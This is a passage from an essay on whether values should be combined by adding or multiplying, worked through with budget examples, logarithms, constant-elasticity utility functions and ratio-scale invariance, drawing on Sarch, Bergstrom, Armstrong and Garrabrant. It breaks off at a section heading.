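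The simplest theory adds the two components. Sarch objects to it by comparing Jerry, who gets enormous pleasure from reading Trash Magazine and accomplishes nothing, with Kerry, who has a quarter of Jerry's pleasure, plus that same amount of success. Addition gives Kerry only half of Jerry's total. Sarch thinks this is the wrong result, because Kerry's success might well make up for the missing pleasure. He also objects that under addition, enough success could make a life arbitrarily good for someone who never enjoyed any of it.

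He first tries setting a minimum for each component, so that nobody can have even a minimally good life without reaching both. This produces sudden jumps in the total. If both minimums are 1,000, a person with 5,000 units of happiness and 999 of success has a total below 2,000. One more unit of success raises it to 6,000.

The Discount/Inflation Theory is smoother. It still adds a contribution from happiness to a contribution from success, but each contribution depends on both components. If *h* is happiness and *a* is success, and both are positive, the contribution from happiness is *h* raised to the power

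*f*(*a*) = 2 / (1 + e^(−*c*(*a* − *t*))),

where *t* is a threshold for success and *c* controls how quickly the power changes. This is a shorter way of writing the function in Sarch's appendix. The power is exactly 1 when success is at the threshold. It falls towards 0 as success falls, so each further unit of happiness counts for less, and rises towards 2 as success rises. The contribution from success depends on happiness in the same way.

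The table applies three formulas to four lives, with both thresholds at 100 and *c* at 0.01. The amounts are invented.

| Life | Happiness | Success | Sum | Product | Discount/Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 36 |
| Kerry | 200 | 200 | 400 | 40,000 | 4,628 |
| Achiever without pleasure | 0 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 36 |
| A little of each | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 8 |

Both the product and the Discount/Inflation Theory rank Kerry's life well above Jerry's, but they differ on whether Jerry's life is better than one with very little of anything. Sarch considers multiplying happiness by success but rejects it because it would make Jerry's life worth nothing. He agrees with people who multiply that a balanced life can be better than a lopsided one with a larger total, but he denies that either component is essential.

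Kerry's case doesn't rule out every kind of addition either. If we took the cube root of each component before adding, Kerry would score higher than Jerry, and the two components would still not interact. The case counts against the linear sum, but we need a further reason to replace it with a product.

Sarch also claims too much when he says the Discount/Inflation Theory prevents someone with almost no success from having an arbitrarily good life. Any fixed positive power of happiness grows without limit as happiness grows. With the settings in the table, Jerry would overtake Kerry if he had about 6.5 million units of happiness. So under the theory, pleasure can still make up for a lack of success, but only in very large amounts.

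Sarch does multiply in one place, to calculate what each project contributes to someone's well-being. He multiplies the project's success by its importance to the person and by its worth, then adds up the results for all the projects. Greg, whose only ambition is to count blades of grass, succeeds completely at something very important to him, but it contributes little because it is hardly worth doing. Multiplying seems natural here because importance and worth determine how much the success counts, rather than being further goods alongside it. Someone defending a product of pleasure, kittens and mathematics on the same grounds would have to argue that each of these goods determines how much the others count, which is much less obvious.

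### Spending the same $600

Suppose someone accepts this and uses the weighted product from the kitten example,

U = *p*³ × *k*² × *m*.

They already have 100 kittens, two units of mathematics and some pleasure. One more kitten multiplies utility by (101/100)², a gain of about 2 per cent. One more unit of mathematics multiplies it by 3/2, a gain of 50 per cent. The amount of pleasure doesn't affect these percentages, as long as it is above zero.

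This comparison is slightly misleading, because a unit of mathematics costs as much as 20 kittens. Twenty more kittens would multiply utility by (120/100)², a gain of 44 per cent, so mathematics is only a slightly better use of $20. After that purchase, another unit of mathematics would add only 33 per cent, so the next $20 would be better spent on kittens.

How should they spend a fresh budget of $600? Let *P*, *K* and *M* be the dollars they spend on pleasure, kittens and mathematics. At the original prices of $10, $1 and $20, they get *P*/10 units of pleasure, *K* kittens and *M*/20 units of mathematics. Utility is therefore

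U = (*P*/10)³ × *K*² × (*M*/20) = *P*³*K*²*M* / 20,000.

We can find the best plan without calculus. Divide the money for pleasure equally among three envelopes and the money for kittens equally between two, and put the money for mathematics in one. The numbers of envelopes match the exponents. The six envelopes always hold $600 in total, and multiplying their contents together gives

(*P*/3)³ × (*K*/2)² × *M* = *P*³*K*²*M* / 108.

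This is utility multiplied by a constant, so the same plan maximizes both. When several positive numbers have a fixed total, their product is largest if they are all equal. For example, 90 × 110 is 9,900, while 100 × 100 is 10,000. Each envelope should therefore hold $100. The person spends $300 on pleasure, $200 on kittens and $100 on mathematics, and gets 30 units of pleasure, 200 kittens and five units of mathematics.

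The same argument works for any number of goods. Each good's budget share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, which here gives 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The argument also works for fractional exponents, since we can multiply them all by the same number to get whole numbers without changing the ranking.

| Plan for $600 | Pleasure | Kittens | Mathematics | Linear sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
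| Only kittens | 0 | 600 | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| One unit each of pleasure and mathematics, the rest on kittens | 1 | 570 | 1 | 28,625 | 324,900 |
| $200 on each good | 20 | 200 | 10 | 12,250 | 3,200,000,000 |
| Shares of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 | 30 | 200 | 5 | 13,125 | 5,400,000,000 |

The plan that is best under the linear sum has zero utility under the product. Adding a token amount of each missing good makes the outcome diverse but leaves utility far below the best possible. Small departures from the best plan lower utility much less. For example, giving up 20 kittens for a sixth unit of mathematics would lower it by about 3 per cent.

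A price change no longer shifts all the spending from one good to another. If kittens cost $2 instead of $1, the person still spends $200 on them and gets 100, and buys as much pleasure and mathematics as before. If kittens stay at $1 but a machine makes pleasure available at 10 cents a unit, as in the layman's worry about wireheading, the person still spends $300 on pleasure and gets 3,000 units, along with the same 200 kittens and five units of mathematics. Under addition with fixed weights, they would have spent everything on the machine.

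### What one more unit adds

We can also check the best plan by looking at marginal values. If the number of kittens rises by a small amount *d*, then *k*² rises by about 2*kd*, and utility rises by about 2*kd* × *p*³ × *m*. This is the same as 2U/*k* multiplied by *d*. The general formula is

marginal value = exponent × utility ÷ amount.

To find what an extra dollar adds, we divide by the good's price. Since the amount multiplied by the price is just the money spent on the good, an extra dollar adds

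exponent × utility ÷ money already spent on that good.

For the best plan, this is 3U/300 for pleasure, 2U/200 for kittens and U/100 for mathematics. All three equal U/100, or 54 million, so the person can't gain by moving a dollar from one good to another. Under the linear sum, the three figures were unequal and never changed, so moving a dollar to kittens was always a gain.

The formula for marginal value includes total utility, so a good keeps its marginal value only while every other good is present. If the person has 600 kittens and nothing else, utility is zero and another kitten adds nothing. A unit of pleasure or mathematics alone adds nothing either, because the other is still missing. But if the person gets one unit of each, utility rises from 0 to 360,000. Someone who considered one purchase at a time would see no reason to buy anything. For the missing goods, the formula gives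 zero divided by zero, so we have to compare the totals directly.

Multiplying values keeps every listed good in the best plan because losing any one of them completely reduces the product to zero, however much of the others remains.

### Mathematics at $1,000,000 a unit

The fixed budget shares may seem too rigid. If the price of mathematics rose from $20 to $1,000,000 a unit, the person would still spend $100 of the $600 on it and would get one ten-thousandth of a unit. Many people who value mathematics would give it up at some price and buy more of the other things they care about. The result is worse if mathematics comes only in whole units. Every purchase the person can afford then has a utility of zero, so the formula ranks 30 units of pleasure and 300 kittens no higher than nothing.

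The shares stay the same when the price of mathematics changes because the product responds to percentage changes in each good. Once the person has spent $100 on mathematics, another dollar buys 1 per cent more of it, whether a unit costs $20 or $1,000,000, which raises utility by 1 per cent. A dollar added to the $300 for pleasure buys a third of a per cent more pleasure, and because the exponent is 3, this also raises utility by about 1 per cent.

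A defender can answer that only the spending is fixed. The amount of mathematics falls 50,000-fold, from five units to one ten-thousandth of a unit, so the person isn't protecting mathematics regardless of its price. Someone determined to keep all five units would have to spend far more on mathematics as the price rose.

The better reply is that a price per unit means little until we know how large the unit is. Suppose a unit of mathematics is a career of 40 years with 250 working days in each. One ten-thousandth of that is a day's work, and $100 may be a sensible price for it. If a unit is instead learning one short proof, maximizing the product still means spending the same sixth of the budget on a ten-thousandth of it, which is absurd because nobody would notice so small an amount.

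So the reply succeeds only when the person can still afford enough of the good to matter. The weighted product is therefore reasonable over a range of prices and amounts, but it isn't an exact account of someone's values at every price. Some formulas between the sum and the product let a good's share of spending fall as its price rises, which suits people who would eventually give up on mathematics. The objection still doesn't justify going back to the linear sum, because a person who adds values gives up mathematics at any price above 50 cents when kittens cost $1.

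## Whether multiplication or diminishing returns keeps several goods

A person who multiplies values keeps buying mathematics at prices where a person who adds them with fixed weights stops buying it. Multiplication can't explain this difference, because we can rewrite the weighted product as a sum without changing any purchase.

### The product as a sum of logarithms

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the logarithm of *p*³ is three times the logarithm of *p*. A larger number also has a larger logarithm, so replacing every utility with its logarithm leaves the ranking as it was. If we write ln for the natural logarithm, the weighted product from the kitten example becomes

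ln U = 3 ln *p* + 2 ln *k* + ln *m*.

The sum of logarithms is an additive function, with one curve for each good. It gives purchase A from the earlier table 11.25 and purchase B 9.00, so A is still better, as it was under the product. The sum and the product rank any two guaranteed combinations the same way if both contain a positive amount of every good. A person who maximized the sum would therefore divide $600 exactly as before. The rankings can differ for lotteries, because taking logarithms changes the gaps between utilities. The sum is also undefined when a good is missing, because zero has no logarithm.

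Under the product, the marginal value of a kitten depended on the pleasure and mathematics in each purchase as well as on the number of kittens. Under the sum of logarithms, it depends only on the number of kittens, so one more adds about 0.098 to A, which has 20, and 0.022 to B, which has 90.

The product and the sum of logarithms lead to the same choices because a buyer who faces no risk needs only the ratio between marginal values, which is the rate at which they would give up one good for another. Under the product, the marginal value of a kitten is 2U/*k* and that of mathematics is U/*m*, so total utility cancels out and the ratio is 2*m*/*k*. Under the sum of logarithms, the marginal values are 2/*k* and 1/*m*, which give the same ratio. Pleasure has a large effect on the marginal value of a kitten under the product, but it changes the marginal value of mathematics by the same proportion,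 so it never changes what the person buys.

### Interactions that no sum can copy

Some interactions between goods do change what people buy, and then no choice of curves can turn the utility function into a sum. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* describes a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of gasoline, but presumably prefers the bicycle if she has none. Her ranking of cars and bicycles depends on how much gasoline she has, which violates the separability condition in Schwarz's argument for adding. By a theorem that Bergstrom credits to the economist Gerard Debreu, an additive utility function for three or more goods exists only if every group of goods is separable from the rest.

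The weighted product passes this test because the rate of exchange between pleasure and mathematics is 3*m*/*p* whether there are few kittens or many. The utility function that added 10 × *p* × *k* to the linear sum fails it. A unit of pleasure is worth four units of mathematics when there are no kittens and 44 when there are 100. That person's values interact, even though the formula is mostly a sum.

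With only two goods there is no third good to cause trouble, and the test is less obvious. Bergstrom compares two formulas that look alike. The function 1 + *x* + *y* + *xy* equals (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*), so taking logarithms turns it into a sum. The function *x* + *y* + *xy*² can't become a sum by any route. To see why, write each combination as (*x*, *y*) and suppose that some additive function *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) gave the same ranking. The combinations (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17, so we would have

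*f*(1) + *g*(1) = *f*(3) + *g*(0) and *f*(3) + *g*(2) = *f*(8) + *g*(1).

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms leaves *f*(1) + *g*(2) = *f*(8) + *g*(0), so the combinations (1, 2) and (8, 0) would have to be equally good, but they score 7 and 8.

So when outcomes are certain, the question of whether someone adds or multiplies their values may have no answer. We can still say whether their rate of exchange between two goods depends on how much they have of a third, and it doesn't if they add at fixed weights or use the weighted product.

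### Three counterexamples

If multiplication doesn't explain why the weighted product keeps every good, we should be able to find products that settle on one good and sums that keep several. Suppose two goods, in amounts *x* and *y*, cost $1 and $10 a unit respectively.

Multiplying values can still lead a person to buy only one good. Suppose utility is e^*x* × e^*y*, where e is about 2.718. This equals e^(*x* + *y*), which rises with *x* + *y*, so it ranks every combination exactly as the unweighted linear sum does. The person therefore buys only the cheap good, however much money they have. With $3, for example, they can buy three units of it for a utility of about 20, while spending $1 on the cheap good and $2 on the expensive one gives about 3.3.

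A person whose utility is a sum can still buy both goods if each has diminishing returns. Suppose utility is √*x* + √*y*, where *x* is the quantity of a good that costs $1 and *y* is the quantity of a good that costs $10, and the budget is $110. Spending everything on the cheap good gives √110, or about 10.49. Spending $100 on it and $10 on the expensive good gives 10 + 1, or 11, which is the highest utility the budget allows.

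With a product, a person may also buy only one good on a small budget and both on a larger one. Bergstrom's (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*) has this effect because it adds one unit to each amount in the simple product *xy*. If the person has none of the expensive good, another dollar spent on the cheap good adds 1 to utility, and a dollar spent on the expensive good adds (1 + *x*)/10. The cheap good adds more per dollar until *x* reaches 9, so the person spends the first $9 on it alone and divides any further money equally between the two. If the expensive good cost $1,000, they would buy none of it until they had spent $999 on the other.

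### How marginal value has to behave

Once we write each of these functions as a sum, the best plan depends on the curve for each good. Suppose a plan spends something on good A and nothing on good B. Moving a small amount of money from A to B loses A's marginal value per dollar, which is finite, and gains B's marginal value per dollar near zero. If B's marginal value grows without limit as the amount of B approaches zero, a small enough transfer gains more than it loses, so the original plan wasn't the best. This is true for any additive function, at any prices and any budget.

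The effect is strong with square roots. If the person with $110 has spent everything on the cheap good, spending one cent less on it lowers utility by less than 0.0005. Spending that cent on a thousandth of a unit of the expensive good raises utility by about 0.03, more than 60 times the loss.

If the marginal value of B at zero is finite, a person with very little money will buy none of B when each dollar does more good elsewhere. They will start buying B only if buying more of the other goods lowers those goods' marginal values far enough. One of Bergstrom's exercises has the utility function 2√*x* + 2√*y* + *z*, in which *z* has a constant marginal value of 1. If *x* and *y* cost $1 a unit and *z* costs $10, the person splits the first $200 equally between *x* and *y* and spends every dollar after that on *z*. Someone with $150 would buy no *z*.

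An additive function can favour a mixture of goods if each good's marginal value falls as its quantity increases. If marginal value also grows without limit as the quantity approaches zero, the best mixture includes some of every good at any budget.

| Utility function | Written as a sum | Marginal value of each good | What $110 buys at $1 and $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^*x* × e^*y* | *x* + *y* | Constant | 110 of the cheap good, 0 of the other |
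| (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*) | ln(1 + *x*) + ln(1 + *y*) | Falls, but is only 1 at zero | 59.5 and 5.05 |
| √*x* + √*y* | Already a sum | Falls, and has no upper limit near zero | 100 and 1 |
| *x* × *y* | ln *x* + ln *y* | Falls, and has no upper limit near zero | 55 and 5.5 |

Marginal value should be examined in the additive form. In the original weighted product, *p*³ × *k*² × *m*, the marginal value of pleasure rises as pleasure accumulates. With one kitten and one unit of mathematics, the second unit of pleasure adds 7 and the third adds 19. After we take logarithms, marginal value falls, with the second unit adding 2.08 and the third 1.22.

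Rewriting the function can't change whether marginal value rises or falls, as long as the function stays a sum and represents the same ranking. Bergstrom shows that any two additive functions for the same ranking differ only in their unit and in the constants added to each curve, so if marginal value falls in one of them, it falls in all of them. Diminishing returns in this sense are a feature of the person's preferences, and they are what keeps several goods in the plan, whether or not the formula contains a multiplication sign.

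### Gentle curves and large budgets

Even slightly diminishing returns can be enough to keep several goods when resources are plentiful. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that is unsure which of two goals is correct. One goal rewards every turn the robot spends on a square to its left, the other rewards every turn on a square to its right, and the robot thinks the left-hand goal is slightly more probable. If every turn on a square is worth the same, its best plan is to go left and stay there forever. If each turn on a square is worth very slightly less than the one before, its best plan is to keep returning to both squares forever.

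This result depends largely on the robot having unlimited time. The first turn on either square has only a finite value, so a robot with just a few turns might still do best by staying on the left.

Armstrong thinks that people fear single-minded maximizers partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns, while the problems they study assume linear values. He writes that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not equivalent to an ideal one. He adds that small errors matter much less when the available trade-offs are curved. With fixed weights, a two-cent rise in the price of a kitten moved the entire $600 from kittens to pleasure. If we keep the same weights but take the square root of each weighted amount before adding, the same rise moves about 60 cents.

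A reader of Armstrong's post reasonably objected that the exact shape of the curves may be hard to discover, and that the wrong shape could cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose utility is √*x* + ln *y* and both goods cost $1. The marginal value of each good rises without limit as its quantity approaches zero, so the person always buys some of both. But the logarithm flattens faster than the square root. The person spends $20 of a $120 budget on the second good, about 17 per cent, but $200 of a $10,200 budget, about 2 per cent, and the share keeps falling as the budget grows. Armstrong replied by suggesting that the functions be rescaled so that slowly diminishing ones don't dominate. In this example, giving the logarithm more weight would delay the decline but wouldn't prevent it.

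### A family that includes the sum and the product

Economists often avoid this drift by giving every good a curve of the same shape. The result is a family of utility functions with a constant **elasticity of substitution**, written σ, which measures how readily the best mix of two goods shifts when their relative cost changes. If one good becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to another, the amount bought relative to the other falls by about σ per cent. For two equally weighted goods, the formula is

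U = (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

*The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) lists the linear sum, the product and the minimum as limiting cases. As σ grows without limit, *r* approaches 1 and the formula becomes *x* + *y*. As σ approaches 1, *r* approaches 0 and the ranking becomes that of *x* × *y*. As σ approaches 0, only the smaller of the two amounts counts, so extra kittens add no value without extra mathematics to match.

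We can find the best plan by making the last dollar spent on each good add the same amount. If the goods cost *c*<sub>x</sub> and *c*<sub>y</sub>, this requires

*x*^(*r* − 1)/*c*<sub>x</sub> = *y*^(*r* − 1)/*c*<sub>y</sub>.

Since *r* − 1 equals −1/σ, rearranging gives

*x*/*y* = (*c*<sub>y</sub>/*c*<sub>x</sub>)^σ.

At prices of $1 and $10, the person therefore buys 10^σ units of the cheap good for each unit of the expensive one. Multiplying each amount by its price gives the budget share of the cheap good:

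*c*<sub>x</sub>^(1 − σ) / (*c*<sub>x</sub>^(1 − σ) + *c*<sub>y</sub>^(1 − σ)).

With more goods, the denominator has one such term for each good. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev also allow unequal weights by multiplying each amount by a weight before raising it to a power, which affects the shares in the same way as dividing the good's price by that weight. These weights don't affect the shares when σ is 1, so to reproduce the kitten example's unequal shares, we would put the weights in front of the powers instead.

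| Elasticity (σ) | Utility function | Share spent on the cheap good | What $110 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Linear sum | 100% | 110 and 0 |
| 2 | (√*x* + √*y*)² | 91% | 100 and 1 |
| 1 | Product | 50% | 55 and 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1/(1/*x* + 1/*y*) | 24% | 26.4 and 8.4 |
| 0 | Minimum | 9% | 10 and 10 |

The product is the point in this family at which price changes don't affect budget shares. When a good becomes more expensive, people spend a smaller share of their budget on it above that point and a larger share below it, where they try to protect the amount they have.

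At an elasticity of 2, if the expensive good rises from $10 to $1,000,000 a unit, a person with $110 spends about a hundredth of a cent on it, which is practically nothing. For any finite elasticity, the person always buys some of both goods, though at high elasticities the amount of the second good may be negligible. If the person wants to spend exactly nothing on mathematics above some price, a function such as (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*) fits better.

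There is a good mathematical reason why this family comes up so often. Bergstrom reports that the economist Abram Bergson proved that if a utility function is additive and budget shares stay the same when the budget grows at fixed prices, each good's curve must be either a weighted logarithm or a weighted power, with the same power for every good. In the proof, scaling up all the amounts together must leave every rate of exchange unchanged, so the marginal values of all goods must fall at the same percentage rate, which happens only with powers and logarithms.

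The assumption about shares is convenient, but it isn't obviously right for ultimate values. The function (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*) violates it, since the cheap good gets 100 per cent of a $9 budget, 54 per cent of a $110 budget and close to 50 per cent of a $1,000 budget. A person who pursues only one good when they have little money and adds others as they can afford them doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

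### Buying a good and needing it

An **essential good** is one without which the whole has no value, whatever else is present. In the constant-elasticity family, every good is essential if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 or less, and no good is essential if σ is above 1. But the person buys every good at any finite σ. With two goods and a σ of 2, for example, the person always buys both, even though either one alone would have some value.

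Suppose the expensive good disappears from the shops. A person whose utility function is √*x* + √*y* can spend their $110 on the cheap good alone, and their utility falls from 11 to 10.49. An extra $11 would make up for the loss, because 121 units of the cheap good also give a utility of 11. A person who multiplies would have zero utility without the expensive good, and no amount of money would make up for the loss.

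These two people may buy exactly the same things. With $110 to spend and prices of $1 and $10, someone who maximizes *x*¹⁰ × *y* spends ten elevenths of the budget on the cheap good, and so also buys 100 units of it and one unit of the other. We could tell the two people apart by changing the prices or by asking what they think of a life without the expensive good. Keeping some of everything is therefore weak evidence that a person regards everything as essential.

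This makes the curved sum a serious alternative to the product. It addresses the layman's worry that a maximizer must settle on one good, without implying that a life with great friendship and knowledge but no kittens is worthless. For the four lives used earlier to test Sarch's theory of well-being, adding the cube roots of happiness and success gives the same ranking as Sarch's much more complicated formula, while the product puts the two one-sided lives last.

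The curved sum also has a drawback, because enough of one good can replace another. In a universe with 100 units each of friendship and fun, the sum of square roots is 20. Doubling the friendship and removing the fun reduces it to 14.1, as Armstrong would expect, but 400 units of friendship with no fun would bring it back to 20. Anyone who thinks that no amount of friendship could make up for the loss of all fun needs either a product or a sum whose curves level off at some maximum.

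### What is a log dollar?

The weighted product and the sum of logarithms rank guaranteed outcomes identically, but Garrabrant (2022) argues in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts on LessWrong, that it still matters which one we write down. He is mainly concerned with averages over uncertain outcomes, or over the people one might turn out to be, though his point applies to goods as well. In the post *The Geometric Expectation*, he grants that maximizing an average of logarithms leads to the same choices as maximizing the corresponding product, but he thinks the product is the simpler idea. Multiplying amounts of wealth and taking the appropriate root gives an answer in dollars, while averaging their logarithms gives an answer in an unfamiliar unit, and he asks, "What even is a log dollar?"

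Garrabrant suspects that people use logarithms because they lack practice thinking in products. In *local memes against geometric rationality*, he adds that someone who thinks they care about a total may be wrong about what they want, because additive things are easier to think about. This could explain why the linear sum seems like the default, but it isn't an objection to the sum of logarithms, because a person who uses that sum makes the same choices as one who multiplies.

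A later attempt to explain the series, *unpacking geometric rationality*, takes a similar view. It accepts that taking logarithms gives the same answer but says the interpretation "becomes trickier", since it is hard to see why anyone would want log dollars unless we think of several parties reaching a bargain.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that a group can spend like one person maximizing a product of several goods, even if no member multiplies anything. For example, three people might share a house. One cares only about pleasure and has $300, one cares only about kittens and has $200, and one cares only about mathematics and has $100. Each spends everything on one good, whatever the prices. Together they buy exactly what one person with $600 would buy by maximizing *p*³ × *k*² × *m*. A single person might likewise treat their values as separate commitments, each with its own allowance.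 The exponents would then give the relative sizes of the allowances, but this leaves open why the allowances should be 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of the budget.

The opposing view, which Bergstrom describes as the "ordinalist" position in economics, is that any two functions that represent the same ranking are equally good and a unit of utility has no meaning of its own. On this view, log dollars are no stranger than the units of *p*³ × *k*² × *m*, which are cubic units of pleasure multiplied by square kittens and by units of mathematics. Garrabrant can avoid these units by taking the sixth root, but the result still mixes different units, because kittens and pleasure, unlike two sums of money, have no common unit.

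Psychologists have had a similar dispute about perception. When people compare two stimuli, they seem to use a single operation, even when asked for a ratio in one task and a difference in another. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) discuss Warren Torgerson's argument that a single two-factor experiment can't reveal whether that operation is division or subtraction, so choosing between them would be a "decision, not a discovery". They also cite work by Birnbaum and Clairice Veit against this conclusion. Decades later, *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison* (2018) described the earlier results as mixed and tried a new kind of task.

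For goods, the extra evidence would have to be more than judgments about which combination is better. Bergstrom suggests, for example, that people may be able to compare the sizes of two improvements. Suppose one person has one unit of pleasure, another has 64, and each has one kitten and one unit of mathematics. Under the sum of logarithms, a second kitten is the same improvement for both. Under the sixth root of the weighted product, it is eight times as large an improvement for the person with 64 units. Someone who is confident that goods make each other more valuable, as Moore's examples suggest, has a reason to prefer the product. Someone who can't compare the two improvements at all has no reason to prefer either formula, at least until the choice involves risk.

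## When proportional effects or arbitrary units force a product

A defender of the product could avoid comparing it with curved sums by finding a reasonable condition that only a product meets. According to one comment in the LessWrong thread, a product is the only way to evaluate several values if the result "scales linearly" with each value when we hold the others constant. This is true on one reading of "linearly" and false on another.

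### Doubling one good doubles the total

Suppose that multiplying the amount of any one good by some number, with the others held fixed, always multiplies utility by the same number. Four units of pleasure are four times one unit, so a life with four units of pleasure must have four times the utility of a life with one unit and the same kittens and mathematics. We can take out the kittens and the mathematics in the same way:

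U(*p*, *k*, *m*) = *p* × U(1, *k*, *m*) = *p* × *k* × U(1, 1, *m*) = *p* × *k* × *m* × U(1, 1, 1).

The last factor, U(1, 1, 1), is a fixed number, so utility is a constant times the product of the goods. The proof works for any number of goods and doesn't assume that the function is smooth or even continuous.

The commenter's formula, *p*³ × *k*² × *m*, doesn't meet this condition, because doubling pleasure multiplies the total by eight. We can include it by relaxing the condition so that each good has its own fixed power. If multiplying pleasure by *t* multiplies utility by *t*³, and the powers for kittens and mathematics are 2 and 1, the same three steps give a constant times *p*³ × *k*² × *m*. Other powers give other weighted products.

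The comment covers such cases with the remark that "we can apply some additional math to the value first", but this allows too much. If any calculation is allowed, we could replace each amount *x* with e^*x*, and the proof would give the product of exponentials from the earlier counterexample, which leads a person to buy only one good. To get a weighted product, we can only allow raising each amount to a positive power.

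### Straight lines that miss the origin

"Scales linearly" can also mean that a graph of utility against the amount of one good is a straight line. The linear sum scales linearly in this sense too, since each kitten adds 50 however many there are, so the product isn't the only function that does.

We can work out every function of two goods that passes. With *y* fixed, utility must have the form A + B*x*, where A and B may depend on *y*. A is the utility when *x* is 0, so it is a straight line in *y*, say *a* + *cy*. B is the utility when *x* is 1 minus the utility when *x* is 0. The difference between two straight lines is another straight line, say *b* + *dy*. Utility is therefore

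*a* + *bx* + *cy* + *dxy*.

The linear sum is the case where *d* is zero, and the product is the case where only *d* is nonzero. Other cases mix the two, such as the earlier function that added 10 × *p* × *k* to the linear sum.

To get the product alone, we need to assume that utility is zero whenever any good is zero. If utility is zero at *x* = 0 for every *y*, then *a* and *c* must both be zero. If it is also zero at *y* = 0 for every *x*, then *b* must be zero too, which leaves *dxy*. With three goods, the assumption removes seven of the eight possible terms, because each of those seven leaves out at least one good.

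"Linearly" therefore has to mean "proportionally", and proportional effects make every good essential. Jerry has great pleasure and no success. Anyone who thinks his life still has some value must reject the condition. They can't be persuaded by it that goods are essential, because accepting the condition already means accepting that.

The commenter didn't think the condition was true of human utility functions in general, but suggested it might sometimes be a useful approximation. This seems right when there is plenty of everything. Suppose someone's utility is really (1 + *p*)(1 + *k*), where neither good is essential. Going from 100 kittens to 200 nearly doubles utility, multiplying it by 1.99, but going from one kitten to two multiplies it by only 1.5. The approximation is worst for people who have very little of some good, and those are the people for whom the product has its most striking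 implications.

In *Comparing Fundamentals of Additive and Multiplicative Aggregation*, Choo and Wedley (2008) raise a different objection, based on decisions with several criteria. They compare two options that have the same score on one criterion and scores of 6 and 1 on another. With the weights they use, multiplying makes the first option 3.83 times as good as the second, whether the shared score is 8 or 1. Adding makes it 2.36 times as good when the shared score is 8 and 4.75 times as good when it is 1. They find it illogical that the shared score makes no difference to the ratio when scores are multiplied.

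But the shared score does matter under the product if we subtract the options' total values instead of dividing them. The first option is ahead by 4.77 when the shared score is 8 and by 2.83 when it is 1, while under the sum it is ahead by 3.75 both times. So the example counts against the product only if ratios of total value are what matter. Someone who agrees with Moore that good things can improve each other might expect knowledge to add more to a happy life than to an unhappy one, as it does under the product.

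### Changing the units

Proportionality is a condition on the sizes of utilities. Choices among guaranteed outcomes can't establish it, because squaring every utility would leave those choices the same but turn a doubling of utility into a quadrupling. A second argument for the product requires only a ranking of outcomes.

The unit we use to measure pleasure is arbitrary. If we chose a unit half as large, every number on the scale would double, but nobody would feel any different. It seems reasonable that this choice shouldn't affect how we rank combinations of goods. If one combination is better than another, it should still be better after we multiply the amount of pleasure in both by the same positive number, and the same should be true of every other good. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, calls the corresponding condition for people's well-being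 Ratio-Scale Invariance.

Suppose the ranking meets this condition for all positive amounts, always prefers more of each good, and is continuous, so that a small enough change in the amounts never reverses a strict preference. Then it must be the ranking given by a weighted product.

The proof is easiest with base-2 logarithms, which count doublings. One unit is zero doublings, two units are one, eight are three, and half a unit is minus one. Changing the unit of a good multiplies all its amounts by the same number, so it adds the same number to each count of doublings. A trade measured in doublings that leaves the person as well off from one starting point must therefore do so from every starting point.

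If the person gains one doubling of pleasure, some loss of mathematics must exactly cancel the gain. Otherwise a doubling of pleasure would outweigh every loss of mathematics, however large. So would any fraction of a doubling, however small. If a hundredth of a doubling failed to outweigh some loss, for example, then repeating that trade a hundred times would give a whole doubling that failed to outweigh a hundred such losses. A gain in pleasure that shrank towards nothing would therefore always make up for a fixed loss of mathematics, which continuity rules out.

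Suppose the loss that cancels one doubling of pleasure is three doublings of mathematics. Repeating the trade shows that two doublings of pleasure are worth six of mathematics. Half a doubling must be worth one and a half, since making the smaller trade twice has to give the larger one, and continuity settles the amounts in between. Suppose also that one doubling of kittens is worth two of mathematics. We can now convert everything into mathematics. Two units of pleasure, four kittens and eight units of mathematics are one, two and three doublings. Together they are worth 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 doublings of mathematics, so the combination is exactly as good as one unit of pleasure, one kitten and 1,024 units of mathematics. In general, the number of doublings is

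3 log₂ *p* + 2 log₂ *k* + log₂ *m*,

which is the logarithm of *p*³ × *k*² × *m*. Different rates of exchange would give different exponents, but never a different kind of formula.

Weymark and Tsui (1997) proved this for groups in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, with each person's utility in place of a good. Every exponent must be positive if a gain for one person always improves the whole when nobody else loses, but some exponents can be zero if only a gain for everyone has to count as an improvement. The theorem determines only the ranking, so the weighted product, its sixth root and its logarithm all satisfy it. It doesn't determine how the person should treat risk.

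Tyson gives a closely related result about goods in *Preference symmetries, partial differential equations, and functional forms for utility*. He asks which changes we can make to every option without affecting a smooth ranking, and works out what each answer implies about the utility formula.

| Change that never affects the ranking | Formula for the ranking |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the amounts of any one good | Weighted product |
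| Adding a fixed amount of any one good | Linear sum |
| Multiplying the amounts of all goods by the same number | Many, including the whole constant-elasticity family |

In the first two rows, people comparing two options can ignore any shared factor if they multiply and any shared amount if they add at fixed weights. If both options come with five extra kittens, someone can leave those kittens out of the comparison when using the linear sum, but not when using the product.

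The third row matters when the goods have a common unit. If we measured pleasure, kittens and mathematics by the hours devoted to each, switching to minutes would multiply all three amounts by 60, and a linear sum would rank everything as before. *Homotheticity and Separability*, a set of course notes in economics, lists the weighted product, the constant-elasticity function and the minimum among the formulas whose rankings also stay the same when all amounts are multiplied by the same factor. We therefore need separate, arbitrary units for each good to rule out every formula except the product.

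### What the condition on units really requires

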